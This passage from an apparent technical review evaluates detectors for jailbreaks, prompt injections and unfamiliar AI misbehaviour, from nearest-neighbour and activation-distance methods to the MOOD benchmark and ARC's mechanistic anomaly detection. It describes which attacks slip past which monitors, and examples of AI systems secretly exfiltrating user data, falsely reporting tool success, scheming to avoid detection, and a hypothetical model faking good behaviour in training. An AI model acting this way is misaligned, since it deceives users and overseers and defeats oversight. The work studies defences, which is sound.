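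T3's good results also depend on which prompts it scores together. Precision and density use only the reference set, but recall and coverage also use the other prompts under test. In a benchmark, hundreds of similar harmful prompts arrive together, so each has close neighbours, which make its reach too short to include any reference prompts. If one of them arrived alone among ordinary requests, its reach would be longer and might well include some. When Ganguly and colleagues removed recall and coverage, the error rate rose from below 2% to between 21% and 35% on the four test sets they tried. The higher rates are probably closer to what to expect on a service where attacks are rare.

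T3 is fairly fast. It checked a batch of 8 to 64 finished replies in 60 to 156 milliseconds, while MD-Judge, a classifier built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, took more than a second. The slowdowns of 1.5% and 6% during generation come from a test with a very small language model, OPT-125M, and 1,000 reference prompts. A larger model would leave less idle time on the graphics processor for T3 to use, but it would also spend longer on each token, so the percentage slowdown could rise or fall.

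### The 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance

In a separate comparison, Ganguly and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance, which takes covariance into account, separated safe from toxic text better than the Euclidean distance, but it did much worse in their larger tests. On 10,000 safe instructions and 2,000 toxic texts, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944 and the Euclidean distance 0.733. In the larger tests, the Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.623 to 0.726 on the six toxicity collections and 0.224 to 0.536 on the six collections of harmful requests.

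The choice of safe texts may explain part of the gap. Another possible cause is data reuse, which separate calibration data avoids. If the 10,000 instructions used to estimate the covariance were also the ones scored, any new text would look more unusual than those instructions, toxic or not. With 1,024 dimensions and Gaussian data, this effect alone would give an AUROC of about 0.96 for distinguishing new *safe* text from those instructions.

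The AUROC values far below 0.5 mean that harmful requests usually lay closer to the mean than safe prompts did. This may be because AdvBench requests are mostly short instructions of a similar form, while the safe prompts vary much more. On AdvBench, flagging the smallest distances would have given an AUROC of 0.73 instead of 0.27. An operator can't know in advance whether an attack will produce unusually small or unusually large distances, so a detector that flags both is safer than one that flags only large distances.

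### Recognising the dataset instead of the harm

Because the safe and harmful texts in most of these tests came from different collections, a detector could score well by recognising social media posts, whether or not they were offensive. Nearly every method Ganguly and colleagues tried could detect a harmless change of subject, separating mathematics problems in the reference set almost perfectly from texts on philosophy or cooking.

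Adding harmless examples from the same source as the harmful ones tests whether a detector responds to the harm or to the source. Suppose a detector flags 98% of offensive posts and 5% of safe instructions. If it flags 10% of harmless posts, it has learned something about offensiveness, but if it flags 95% of them, it has mostly learned to recognise posts. In Chen and colleagues' results, new kinds of harmless text pushed some AUROCs below 0.5, which suggests that the second outcome is common. WildGuardMix, another of T3's benchmarks, has harmless prompts that could have served as this control, but the test used safe prompts from the usual collections.

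OR-Bench is the best available check on T3, because its harmless and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark and the harmless ones sound alarming. The Gaussian-mixture version of T3 caught 78% of the harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%. Two trained classifiers, LlamaGuard 3 and DuoGuard, caught 85% and 57%. T3 therefore detects some of the difference in meaning between harmful and harmless prompts, at least when its reference set includes thousands of harmless prompts of the same kind and it scores the harmful ones together.

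The test on HILL, the jailbreak that imitates a student's questions, is less convincing. T3 caught 44 of the 46 attacks, but the safe prompts were general instructions from the Dolly collection, and real questions from students would have been the right comparison. A tutoring service would need to test T3 on such questions before relying on the result.

The same sensitivity to topic can help when a service has a narrow purpose, because attacks are then more likely to differ from normal use. A request about making explosives is unusual for a bank's assistant, however politely the user phrases it, but less so for a general assistant, which receives many harmless chemistry questions.

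### Following a prompt through the layers

An attack that looks ordinary as text may still produce unusual activations partway through the model. Zhang and colleagues compared activations for harmless prompts, harmful requests and jailbreaks at every layer. The jailbreaks tended to resemble harmful requests in the middle layers and then move toward harmless prompts in the later ones, as the model became more likely to comply.

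MTK, one of the detectors compared in the previous section, measures this movement with ranks. At each layer, it sorts its 1,600 harmless and harmful reference prompts by distance from the new prompt, then averages the positions of the ten nearest harmless ones. If no harmful prompt is closer than these ten, they hold positions 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If 30 harmful prompts are closer than all of them, the average is 35.5. A model with 32 layers gives 32 averages, which MTK passes to an *isolation forest* trained only on harmless prompts. The forest splits the data at random and flags points that it can isolate in few splits as anomalies. Ranks don't depend on the scale of the activations, so MTK avoids estimating a covariance matrix. It requires examples of harmful requests but not of jailbreaks.

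MTK's average AUROC across ten kinds of jailbreak was between 0.923 and 0.953 on four models, and it had the best score in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. Zhang and colleagues also report recall at several false-positive rates for GCG, the attack that adds a machine-optimised string. The table compares MTK's recall with HiddenDetect's.

| False-positive rate | MTK recall | HiddenDetect recall |
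| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 19% | 3% |
| 1% | 74% | 52% |
| 2.5% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 93% | 83% |
| 10% | 95% | 88% |

The 74% at a 1% false-positive rate is for one attack. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on real users' prompts and found much lower averages across twelve jailbreak families.

MTK also raised few false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to bake a bomb-shaped cake. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, it flagged only 2% of these. However, 200 of its 800 harmless reference prompts came from OR-Bench, which also supplied these dangerous-sounding test prompts. AdvBench also supplied both some of the harmful reference prompts and all the requests behind the jailbreaks. When Zhang and colleagues tried nine other combinations of reference collections on Llama 2, MTK's AUROC averaged 0.880, compared with 0.940 in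 the main test.

Seven rival detectors also received extra training on alarming but harmless prompts. False alarms on such prompts fell for all seven, but recall also fell for six, in one case from 73% to 41%.

### Following the reply as the model writes it

A prompt can disguise its purpose more easily than a harmful answer can, so *TrajGuard* scores the activations of each token the model generates. In its measurements, the activations at the end of a jailbreak prompt often looked harmless, then drifted toward those of harmful requests during the reply. The drift happened almost at once on Vicuna but took more than 37 tokens on Llama 2.

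The detector first fits one Gaussian to the activations of 8,000 harmless instructions and another to those of 10,000 harmful ones, at each of eight layers. It then works as follows:

1. For each new token and layer, subtract the squared Mahalanobis distance to the harmful mean from the squared distance to the harmless mean. A high result means the activations are closer to the harmful examples.
2. Average the results over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the layers.
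3. Smooth this average over time, and pause the reply if it stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row.
4. Ask a judge, which is the same language model with a special prompt, whether the conversation so far is safe.
5. Stop the reply if the judge finds it unsafe. Otherwise, reset the score and continue.

The tests covered twelve kinds of jailbreak and four models. On average, 65% of jailbreaks produced a harmful reply without the defence and 5% did with it, so the system stopped about 92% of those that would have worked. It was least effective against ciphers, where the success rate fell only from 29% to 14%. The alarm came after 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, but after about 86 for DeepInception, which hides a request in nested fiction. A service that shows text as the model writes it would need to hold back at least that many tokens to keep users from reading the start of a harmful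 answer.

These figures are for the whole system, and much of its precision comes from the judge. With the distance score alone, false alarms on harmless prompts rose by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for the full system. Running the judge every 40 tokens, without the distance score, gave the same false-positive rate but added 750 milliseconds per reply instead of 190. The distance score's proven benefit is therefore saving computation. It triggered the judge only 0.06 times per ordinary request, but 0.47 times per harmless question that sounded sensitive.

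### Comparing distances to harmless and harmful examples

Subtracting one distance from another, as *TrajGuard* does, changes what a detector can find. In an invented example, the harmless mean is at (0, 0), the harmful mean is at (10, 0), and both groups have variance one in every direction.

| Input | Squared distance to harmless mean | Squared distance to harmful mean | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
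| (0, 0), an ordinary request | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| (10, 0), a familiar attack | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| (0, 10), something new | 100 | 200 | −100 |

The plain distance flags both the familiar attack and the new input. The difference flags only the attack and scores the new input the same as an ordinary request. This is an advantage when the new input is a harmless request in an unfamiliar language, but a serious weakness when it is a new kind of attack. When the two groups have the same covariance, the difference is equivalent to a linear classifier, so this kind of method is more like a trained classifier than a detector fitted only to normal use.

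*Representational contrastive scoring* (RCS), which Hua, Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 for models that accept images, belongs to this family. As Azov and colleagues describe it, RCS learns from labelled examples a transformation of the activations that brings out safety-related differences. It then compares a new input's distances to harmless and harmful examples at one chosen layer. One version uses the Mahalanobis distance and another uses nearest neighbours.

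Azov and colleagues compared the nearest-neighbour version with their own detector, SALLIE, which skips the learned transformation. At each layer, SALLIE finds the 3 to 11 nearest neighbours among about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples and calculates the share that are malicious, then averages the shares over a range of layers. The tests covered text and image attacks, including *prompt injections*, which are instructions in a user's message or in outside material, such as a web page, that try to override the application's own.

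| Method | Text jailbreaks caught | Text injections caught | Image jailbreaks caught | Image injections caught | FPR, text | FPR, images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALLIE, Phi-3.5 | 61% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 11% |
| SALLIE, Gemma-3 | 80% | 75% | 76% | 68% | 6% | 0% |
| SALLIE, SmolVLM2 | 70% | 24% | 0% | 41% | 0.2% | 0% |
| RCS, Phi-3.5 | 83% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 32% | 9% |
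| RCS, Gemma-3 | 69% | 69% | 100% | 85% | 4% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini as judge | 93% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 0% | 0.2% |

On Phi-3.5, RCS caught more text attacks than SALLIE but flagged about a third of harmless text, which few services could accept. Both methods exceeded their target false-positive rate of 0.1% on some models. RCS results also varied with the random seed, and the table gives averages over three seeds.

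GPT-4.1-Mini, a small 2025 model with no special training for the task, did better than both detectors on text, although it has to generate an answer for each input. If an operator can run such a model on every input, it is the stronger choice for text, and the detectors are more useful as a fast first check.

Some of the harmless texts in the injection test were matched to the attacks, which reduces the risk that a detector was only recognising the dataset. But the training data contained other examples from the same collection, so the test doesn't measure how well SALLIE or RCS would catch a kind of injection absent from the training data.

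### Attacks in images

The image results are harder to trust. Many of the attacks are pictures of written instructions, while the harmless examples come from collections of questions about images, so the two look different regardless of harm. The text accompanying the images can also reveal which inputs are attacks. Azov and colleagues tested EEG-Defender, a detector that ignores images, and it flagged every image jailbreak and 91% of the image injections, but only 53% of harmless image inputs. If the text did not help distinguish attacks, the detector would have flagged attacks and harmless inputs at about the same rate.

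With settings shared across models, recalibrating only SALLIE's threshold on Phi-3.5 raised its F1 score on images from 0.50 to 0.99, with no false alarms. The same step made no difference on Gemma-3.

*SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector without real attacks by making artificial ones from harmless pairs of images and text. The three alterations are mismatching the image and the text, inserting harmful concepts from a list based on safety policies, and adding formats that attackers use to disguise requests. The detector learns a score for each kind of alteration from the embeddings of CLIP, a widely used encoder for images and text, and adds the scores together. The choice of alterations depends on what people already know about real attacks, so the detector may do less well on an attack that involves none of the three.

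SelfGuard, which combines three scores, had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 on three collections of image jailbreaks. Each score alone reached between 0.782 and 0.916, so combining them clearly helps. In a similar test, MTK averaged 0.940 on one model and 0.924 on another when its reference examples included images. The harmless inputs in both tests came from a single collection, MM-Vet.

Jing and colleagues then made the harmless inputs more unusual by adding instruction-style templates, longer questions and questions that need several steps of reasoning. SelfGuard caught 99.1% of attacks in this test but flagged 20.2% of the harmless inputs. Among the competing methods, a version of HiddenDetect had the fewest false alarms, flagging 26.6% of the harmless inputs and catching 89.5% of attacks.

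### Which signals catch which attacks

Attackers who know how a detector works can often avoid it, so results on published attacks are an upper bound on what it would catch in practice. The table includes some results from earlier sections. Its percentages come from tests with different prompts and thresholds, so they can't be used to rank the signals.

| Signal | Catches well | Catches poorly |
| --- | --- | --- |
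| Perplexity in a sliding window | Machine-optimised strings | Fluent jailbreaks, plainly worded harmful requests |
| Neighbours among text embeddings (T3) | Toxic and hateful posts, 81–98% at 5% FPR | Harmful requests in five of six collections, 19–46% at 5% FPR |
| Ranks across layers (MTK) | GCG, 93% at 5% FPR | SAA, a template with a machine-optimised suffix, on some models |
| Distances during the reply, with a judge (*TrajGuard*) | GCG, 99% of successful attacks stopped | Ciphers, about half stopped |
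| Labelled neighbours (SALLIE on Phi-3.5) | Image jailbreaks and injections, 100% at 11% FPR | Text jailbreaks and injections, 61% and 68% at 0.5% FPR |
| Artificial attacks (SelfGuard) | Image jailbreaks, 99% at 20% FPR | Not tested on text alone |

Checking the reply gives an operator a second chance to catch fluent attacks that pass every check on the prompt. Ciphers remain difficult for *TrajGuard*, but a service with a narrow purpose, like the hypothetical bank, could simply ask customers to rephrase any message that isn't readable English or Spanish, with little inconvenience to them.

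## Adding an anomaly detector to a trained safety classifier

A safety classifier tends to miss kinds of harm that were absent from its training data. An added anomaly detector may catch some of these, and the classifier may catch some of the harmful conversations that the detector tends to miss because they resemble ordinary ones. However, the detector may also flag harmless conversations that are unfamiliar.

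Existing safety classifiers can perform much worse on unfamiliar inputs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score on public benchmarks, 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on novel prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's score fell by only 6.5 percentage points. In a preliminary test for *AdaptiveGuard*, LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts, but only 12% when the same prompts were written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that classifiers for prompt attacks also do much worse when tested on entire datasets left out of training.

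These results are hard to interpret because outsiders rarely know what a commercial classifier was trained on. For example, Young suspects that Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on some of the public benchmark prompts. A researcher could try to invent new kinds of harm to test on, but developers would soon add them to the next classifier's training data.

### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues avoided this by controlling the training data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has a training set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from a public collection of conversations. One language model wrote replies with a chosen degree of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful each reply was. Detectors may use only this data, a general set of instruction-following examples, and a pretrained model.

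The benchmark then tests seven kinds of misbehaviour that the training set leaves out:

- *Jailbreaks*, such as a harmful request written in a simple cipher.
- *False reports about tools*, where the assistant calls a tool it doesn't have or says that a failed call succeeded.
- *Hidden tool use*. In one example, a user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant secretly emails the user's data to someone else before answering.
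- *Insecure code*, such as a web page that lets visitors tamper with its database.
- *Scheming*, where the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful plan and a wish to avoid detection.
- *Extreme flattery*.
- *Controlling replies*, which subtly push the user towards harmful or compromising behaviour.

To check that these kinds were missing from the training data, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the data for each one. For most kinds, it found matches in less than 1% of conversations, but the rate was 7.8% for controlling replies and 2.9% for jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches to the language model's mistakes. If some were genuine, they would help explain why the classifier did so well on controlling replies.

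The models' pretraining data surely included internet text about flattery and insecure code. But Feng and colleagues argue that a model learns which behaviour counts as unsafe mainly from later training, so the test still resembles a new failure in a deployed system.

### Combining the two scores

The combined score is a weighted sum:

combined score = classifier score + λ × anomaly score

A larger λ gives unfamiliarity more influence. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. They did not use any of the seven unfamiliar kinds to choose λ, since doing so would have given the detector an unfair advantage on the test.

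For example, suppose that for every λ the alarm threshold equals the combined score of a safe conversation with a classifier score of 2 and a Mahalanobis distance of 60. The threshold is then 2 + 60λ. A borderline unsafe conversation of a familiar kind, with a classifier score of 2.5 and a distance of 55, has a combined score of 2.5 + 55λ. It reaches the threshold only if λ is at most 0.1. If this is the first familiar unsafe conversation to fall below the threshold as λ increases, the rule sets λ to 0.1, and the threshold becomes 8.

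| Conversation | Classifier score | Distance | Combined score | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary safe question | −4 | 60 | 2 | No |
| Borderline unsafe reply, familiar kind | 2.5 | 55 | 8 | Yes |
| New jailbreak | 1 | 80 | 9 | Yes |
| Insecure code | −5 | 90 | 4 | No |
| Harmless question in Swahili | −1 | 100 | 9 | Yes |

The classifier alone would have missed the jailbreak, because the jailbreak's score of 1 is below the threshold of 2. The insecure code is even further from normal, but its classifier score is so low that the sum stays low. A weighted sum therefore works best on conversations where the classifier is already somewhat uncertain.

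An operator could instead give each score its own threshold and raise an alarm when either score crosses its threshold. With a threshold of 85 on distance, the insecure code in the example would raise an alarm. But both thresholds would have to be stricter to keep the total false-positive rate at 1%, so some familiar harms would get through. Feng and colleagues don't report results for this rule or for the Mahalanobis distance alone, so their results don't show which would do better. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) studied the related problem of a classifier that should decline both unfamiliar inputs and inputs it is likely to get wrong. They concluded that simply reusing existing scores for the two purposes may be inadequate.

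Requiring both systems to flag a prompt saves computation, but it can't catch an attack that the classifier would have missed. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* describes a detector that tracks how uncertain the model is about each next token, and runs the classifier LLaMA Guard only on prompts where that uncertainty shows a sustained rise. On 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, this avoided 42.2% of the calls to LLaMA Guard, with an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.81 for LLaMA Guard alone.

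### What the detectors added

The table gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate for classifiers built on Gemma 2 9B. For the last column, Feng and colleagues put the Mahalanobis distance and perplexity on a common scale and averaged them to get the anomaly score.

| Kind of conversation | Classifier | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
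| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

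With both detectors, the system caught about 408 of the 583 jailbreaks, compared with 270 for the classifier alone. Detection of scheming and flattery also improved by at least 10 percentage points. But the combination still missed about 60% of the unfamiliar misbehaviour on average, and nearly all of the insecure code and deceptive tool use. Adding perplexity to the Mahalanobis distance reduced recall on those three kinds.

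Two other methods were less useful. Feng and colleagues trained five classifiers and took the highest score, hoping that the classifiers would score unfamiliar conversations differently. The scores were so similar that average recall was 37.1%, slightly worse than with one classifier. They also prompted an instruction-tuned model for its certainty about whether each conversation was acceptable. Adding the resulting score to the classifier's score raised average recall to 41.2% on Gemma 2 9B, but lowered it slightly on the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B.

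### Why deceptive tool use and insecure code got through

The classifier apparently learned to mistake tool calls for a sign of safety, because in its training data tool calls always succeeded and conversations with them were labeled "safe".

Perplexity misses these failures because so few tokens are unusual. In one test conversation, a user asks for a playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. Nearly every word of that reply would be correct if the call had succeeded. The reply is wrong only because it contradicts the error message, and averaging over the whole conversation dilutes any surprise from that contradiction.

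The Mahalanobis results are harder to explain. Insecure code and false reports about tools both lay far from the line of familiar conversations in Feng and colleagues' plot of activations from their Qwen2.5 32B classifier. Both had the largest relative gains from adding the Mahalanobis distance, but the absolute gains were tiny. Recall rose from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 0.6% to 3.6% on false reports about tools.

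The plot helps explain which kinds benefited most in relative terms, but not why the system still missed nearly all of the insecure code. One possible reason is the weighted sum, since a confident "safe" score can cancel a large distance. Another is that a point that looks isolated in a two-dimensional plot can have an ordinary distance when thousands of other directions are included. Reporting recall for the distance alone would help distinguish these explanations.

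Training can also remove information that a detector needs. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives a proof, under idealised assumptions, that a network trained to separate classes within a single domain, such as medical images, discards the features that distinguish that domain from others. This suggests taking activations from the pretrained model instead of the classifier, although the classifier's last-token activations worked better in Feng and colleagues' comparison. That may be because fine-tuning preserved much of what the pretrained model had learned.

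In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the broader criticism that distance in a classifier's activations measures whether the *features* are unusual, not whether the input is. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats.

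In larger image models, Li and colleagues raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the directions most useful for detecting a particular kind of anomaly. But the best directions for one kind worsened detection of others, and choosing them requires examples. They also found that combining distances with the classifier's outputs did not solve the problem. This criticism applies to the Mahalanobis part of MOOD's combination, and makes it less likely that a better formula would bring a large improvement. The measured gain on jailbreaks is still valid, since a detector can be useful without recognising every unfamiliar input.

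Taking the second signal from a different model may help, because an attack built to fool a classifier may also make that classifier's activations look normal. Leong found some support for this with a stream monitor. Machine-optimised suffixes that fooled one classifier raised the scores of another, Llama Guard, and the monitor on Llama Guard's scores detected the change in 14 of 40 runs.

### Stricter thresholds and larger classifiers

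The benefit depends heavily on how many false alarms the operator can accept.

| False-positive rate | Classifier | With Mahalanobis | With both detectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 33.7% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 1% | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |
| 2% | 44.1% | 56.3% | 50.2% |

These averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. The detector figures at 1% come from an appendix and are slightly lower than those in the main results. At 0.5%, the detectors add less than two percentage points, and that gain is uncertain because only about 11 of the 2,160 safe conversations lie above the threshold. At 2%, the Mahalanobis distance adds 12 points. Most services need a very low false-positive rate before they can block requests, so the combination looks better suited to choosing conversations for a second check.

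Feng and colleagues also report that adding detectors helped more than using a classifier 20 times larger. Qwen2.5 1.5B with both detectors averaged 36.7%, while Qwen2.5 32B without them averaged 36.0%. The small system had much higher recall on scheming (43.3% against 24.8%) but lower recall on controlling replies (74.2% against 86.3%). Most of its advantage on scheming came from the small classifier itself, which caught 35.8% without the detectors.

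The result did not carry over to Gemma. The 2B model with both detectors averaged 34.8%, while the 27B classifier alone averaged 40.4%. Adding detectors to a small classifier still takes little compute, but one near-tie in one family of models isn't enough to conclude that a small classifier with detectors can replace a larger one.

### More varied training data

Training the classifier on more kinds of harm worked better than adding detectors. When Feng and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on six of the seven unfamiliar kinds and tested it on the one left out, recall averaged 51.8% across the seven tests. The original classifier with both detectors averaged 39.2% on the same kinds. Broader training also beat the best detector combination on each of the other five models.

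Much of this gain came from deceptive tool use and scheming. Recall rose from 0.6% to 30.7% on false reports about tools, from 2.8% to 40.7% on hidden tool use, and from 37.1% to 81.6% on scheming. The two kinds of deceptive tool use resemble each other, so training on one helps with the other. A new kind of failure might not resemble anything in the training data. The detectors still had higher recall on jailbreaks (70.0% against 61.2%), and neither approach caught more than 2% of insecure code.

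Feng and colleagues tested whether variety helps in itself, beyond these similarities. They trained six separate classifiers, each with one extra kind of harm, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. The single classifier trained on all six kinds clearly beat the six combined only on hidden tool use and scheming, so they consider variety alone unreliable.

However, this comparison favours the separate classifiers. Each had its own 1% false-positive rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations. Setting their combined rate to 1% would lower their recall and make the single classifier look better. An operator should therefore broaden the training data first and then test whether a detector still adds anything. Feng and colleagues did not report results for adding a detector to a classifier trained on the broader data.

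### Harmless novelty

In the Swahili test from the first section, adding the Mahalanobis distance to the classifier raised the share of harmless Swahili conversations flagged from zero to 98.4%, while adding perplexity raised it only to 10.9%. Average recall with perplexity was just 1.7 percentage points lower than with the distance, so perplexity is the better choice for an operator who expects many unfamiliar but harmless requests and can't review them.

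The arithmetic of covariance makes it plausible that adding only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set cut the 98.4% to 7.6%. Suppose the reference set contains 40,000 conversations, and writing in Swahili shifts the activations by 100 standard deviations in one direction. Adding 20 such conversations raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 6, so the same shift measures only about 41 standard deviations. However large the original shift was, it can't measure more than √(40,000/20), or about 45, standard deviations after the 20 are added.

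The added variance makes every shift in that direction look smaller, including one from a harmful request in Swahili, so the detector could miss such a request. Average recall did not fall after the repair, but none of the harmful test sets was in Swahili. An operator who adds a language to the reference set should also test harmful requests in that language.

The repair would probably be harder in practice than in this test. The test conversations were machine translations, so they differed from the reference set in a single, uniform way. Real Swahili speakers would also discuss different subjects, use different slang and mix languages. Even after the repair, harmless Swahili conversations raised alarms more than seven times as often as familiar ones.

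Operators can begin the repair for unanticipated harmless inputs only after the false alarms start. If a new use appears 100 times a day, reviewers could collect 20 examples within hours, but if it appears once a week, this would take 20 weeks, and nearly every such request might raise an alarm in the meantime. An operator can reduce the problem before launch by translating safe conversations into many languages and adding specialist documents, code and unusual formats, though this covers only the kinds of novelty that someone anticipated.

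### Sending novelty to reviewers

One solution is to let the classifier make the immediate decision and use the anomaly score to find material for its next version. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the security company Sangfor. The system computes an embedding of each conversation and measures its average distance from the ten nearest training examples. It keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data and groups similar ones. When a group reaches 30 conversations, staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, harmless drift or noise.

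If an unfamiliar conversation contains a new kind of harm, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, and the system retrains the classifier on a selection of them. A full update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff work. After one update, the F1 score on false claims about which country a territory belongs to rose from 0.25 to 0.99. The new examples become part of the training data, so later conversations of the same kind no longer look unfamiliar.

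Under this arrangement, harmless novel inputs take up reviewers' time but don't cause users to lose access. However, a new attack gets through until enough examples accumulate, and a rare attack may never form a group of 30. Ming and colleagues also say that customers report most new categories of harm, and they don't say how many the novelty score found. Their good results therefore support fast retraining more than anomaly detection.

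They also tested AdaptiveGuard, which uses the Mahalanobis distance to decide when to retrain. In its developers' own test, AdaptiveGuard detected 95.5% of unseen jailbreaks, although its training had included other jailbreaks as examples of unusual inputs. On Sangfor's six new threats, its detector flagged between 20% and 60% of the examples for four threats and none for the other two, which were false territorial claims and dangerous safety advice, such as turning on an exhaust fan during a gas leak. Sangfor has an interest in this comparison, but a detector of unusual inputs would be expected to miss harmful text that reads like an ordinary statement.

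Combining distance with other scores has a longer track record in judging the quality of a model's output. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarise BBC articles and tested it on other text. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424 at recognising CNN and Daily Mail articles as unfamiliar, while the Mahalanobis distance of the summary's activations had an AUROC of 0.944. On unfamiliar articles, perplexity combined with a distance score was much better at identifying good summaries than perplexity alone. The same combination may help an operator decide which replies to check for mistakes, even when it misses deliberate deception.

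## Detecting that a model answers for an unusual internal reason

A model can give a familiar-looking answer for a new reason, and a detector that only looks for unusual conversations will miss it. In ARC's example, a model predicts what a vault's cameras will show, and a robber might replace the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The predicted picture normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable object, but during the heist it does so because the robber copied the diamond's appearance.

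ARC proposes finding an explanation for the model's output on normal inputs, then checking whether that explanation holds for each new input. Let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[f] be its average over the reference set. For a new input x*, the detector estimates how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on the reference set. If those mechanisms explain little of the deviation, the detector raises an alarm.

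The method might also help against deception. ARC describes a video-prediction model that has acquired the goal of increasing paperclip production. In training it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. After deployment it gives deliberately wrong predictions to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the model, but ARC hopes a detector could still tell them apart, because the predictions vary with the model's beliefs in training and with its strategy afterwards. An alarm would let the developer shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged input, but this would not be enough in settings where even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic.

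### Heuristic arguments and covariance propagation

ARC doesn't expect to prove why a large network behaves as it does, so it wants a weaker kind of explanation, called a *heuristic argument*. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts by assuming that two quantities are independent until someone finds a connection between them. For example, a random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Treating x and x + 1 as independent gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² that both are prime, which implies that there are infinitely many such pairs. The estimate fails once someone notices that one of the two numbers must be even.

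In a neural network, covariances between internal quantities can supply these connections. *Covariance propagation* starts with the means and covariances of the inputs and calculates those of each later quantity in turn. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means. For a product, the rule is

mean(ab) = mean(a) × mean(b) + cov(a, b)

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the method with a small circuit that multiplies a = z₁ + z₂ by b = 1 + z₂. The inputs z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussians, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

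1. The mean of a is 0, and the mean of b is 1.
2. If a and b were independent, the mean of the output would be 0 × 1 = 0.
3. But z₂ is part of both factors. Its covariance with itself is its variance, 1. Adding a constant to one factor and the independent input z₁ to the other does not change this, so cov(a, b) = 1.
4. The mean of the output is therefore 0 × 1 + 1 = 1.

Multiplying out the brackets gives z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ + z₂². The last term has a mean of 1 and the others have a mean of zero, so the answer is exact. The calculation also shows that the output averages 1 only because z₂ feeds both factors.

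Covariance propagation becomes less accurate as calculations get longer. To find the covariance of a product with other quantities, it assumes that they are all jointly Gaussian, but multiplication breaks this assumption. Suppose a circuit squares a standard Gaussian input three times, which gives its eighth power. Covariance propagation estimates the output's mean as 25, but the true mean is 105. Christiano and colleagues found that tracking relationships among three or more quantities improved their estimates but required more computation.

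A large network also has too many pairs of quantities to track efficiently, and skipping some can give impossible results. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and Y has a covariance of 0.9 with both X and Z. If the method skips the covariance of X and Z, treating it as zero, it estimates the mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, although the mean of a square can't be negative. Guessing 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance gives a sensible 0.42. Christiano and colleagues had no efficient, general method for repairing estimates this way.

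### From an explanation to an alarm

An invented example, based on a proposal in ARC's essay, shows how covariances could help detect tampering. The vault has a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Inside the model, s represents whether the diamond is safe and t represents whether someone has tampered with the sensors, both measured as deviations from their averages. The model predicts s + t for each sensor. On the reference set, s and t are independent, with variances of 0.99 and 0.01. The covariance between the two predictions is therefore 1.00, and s accounts for 99% of it, so an explanation based only on s is nearly complete.

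| New input | s | t | Product of the two predictions | Part explained by s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond is safe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Someone has tampered with both sensors | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

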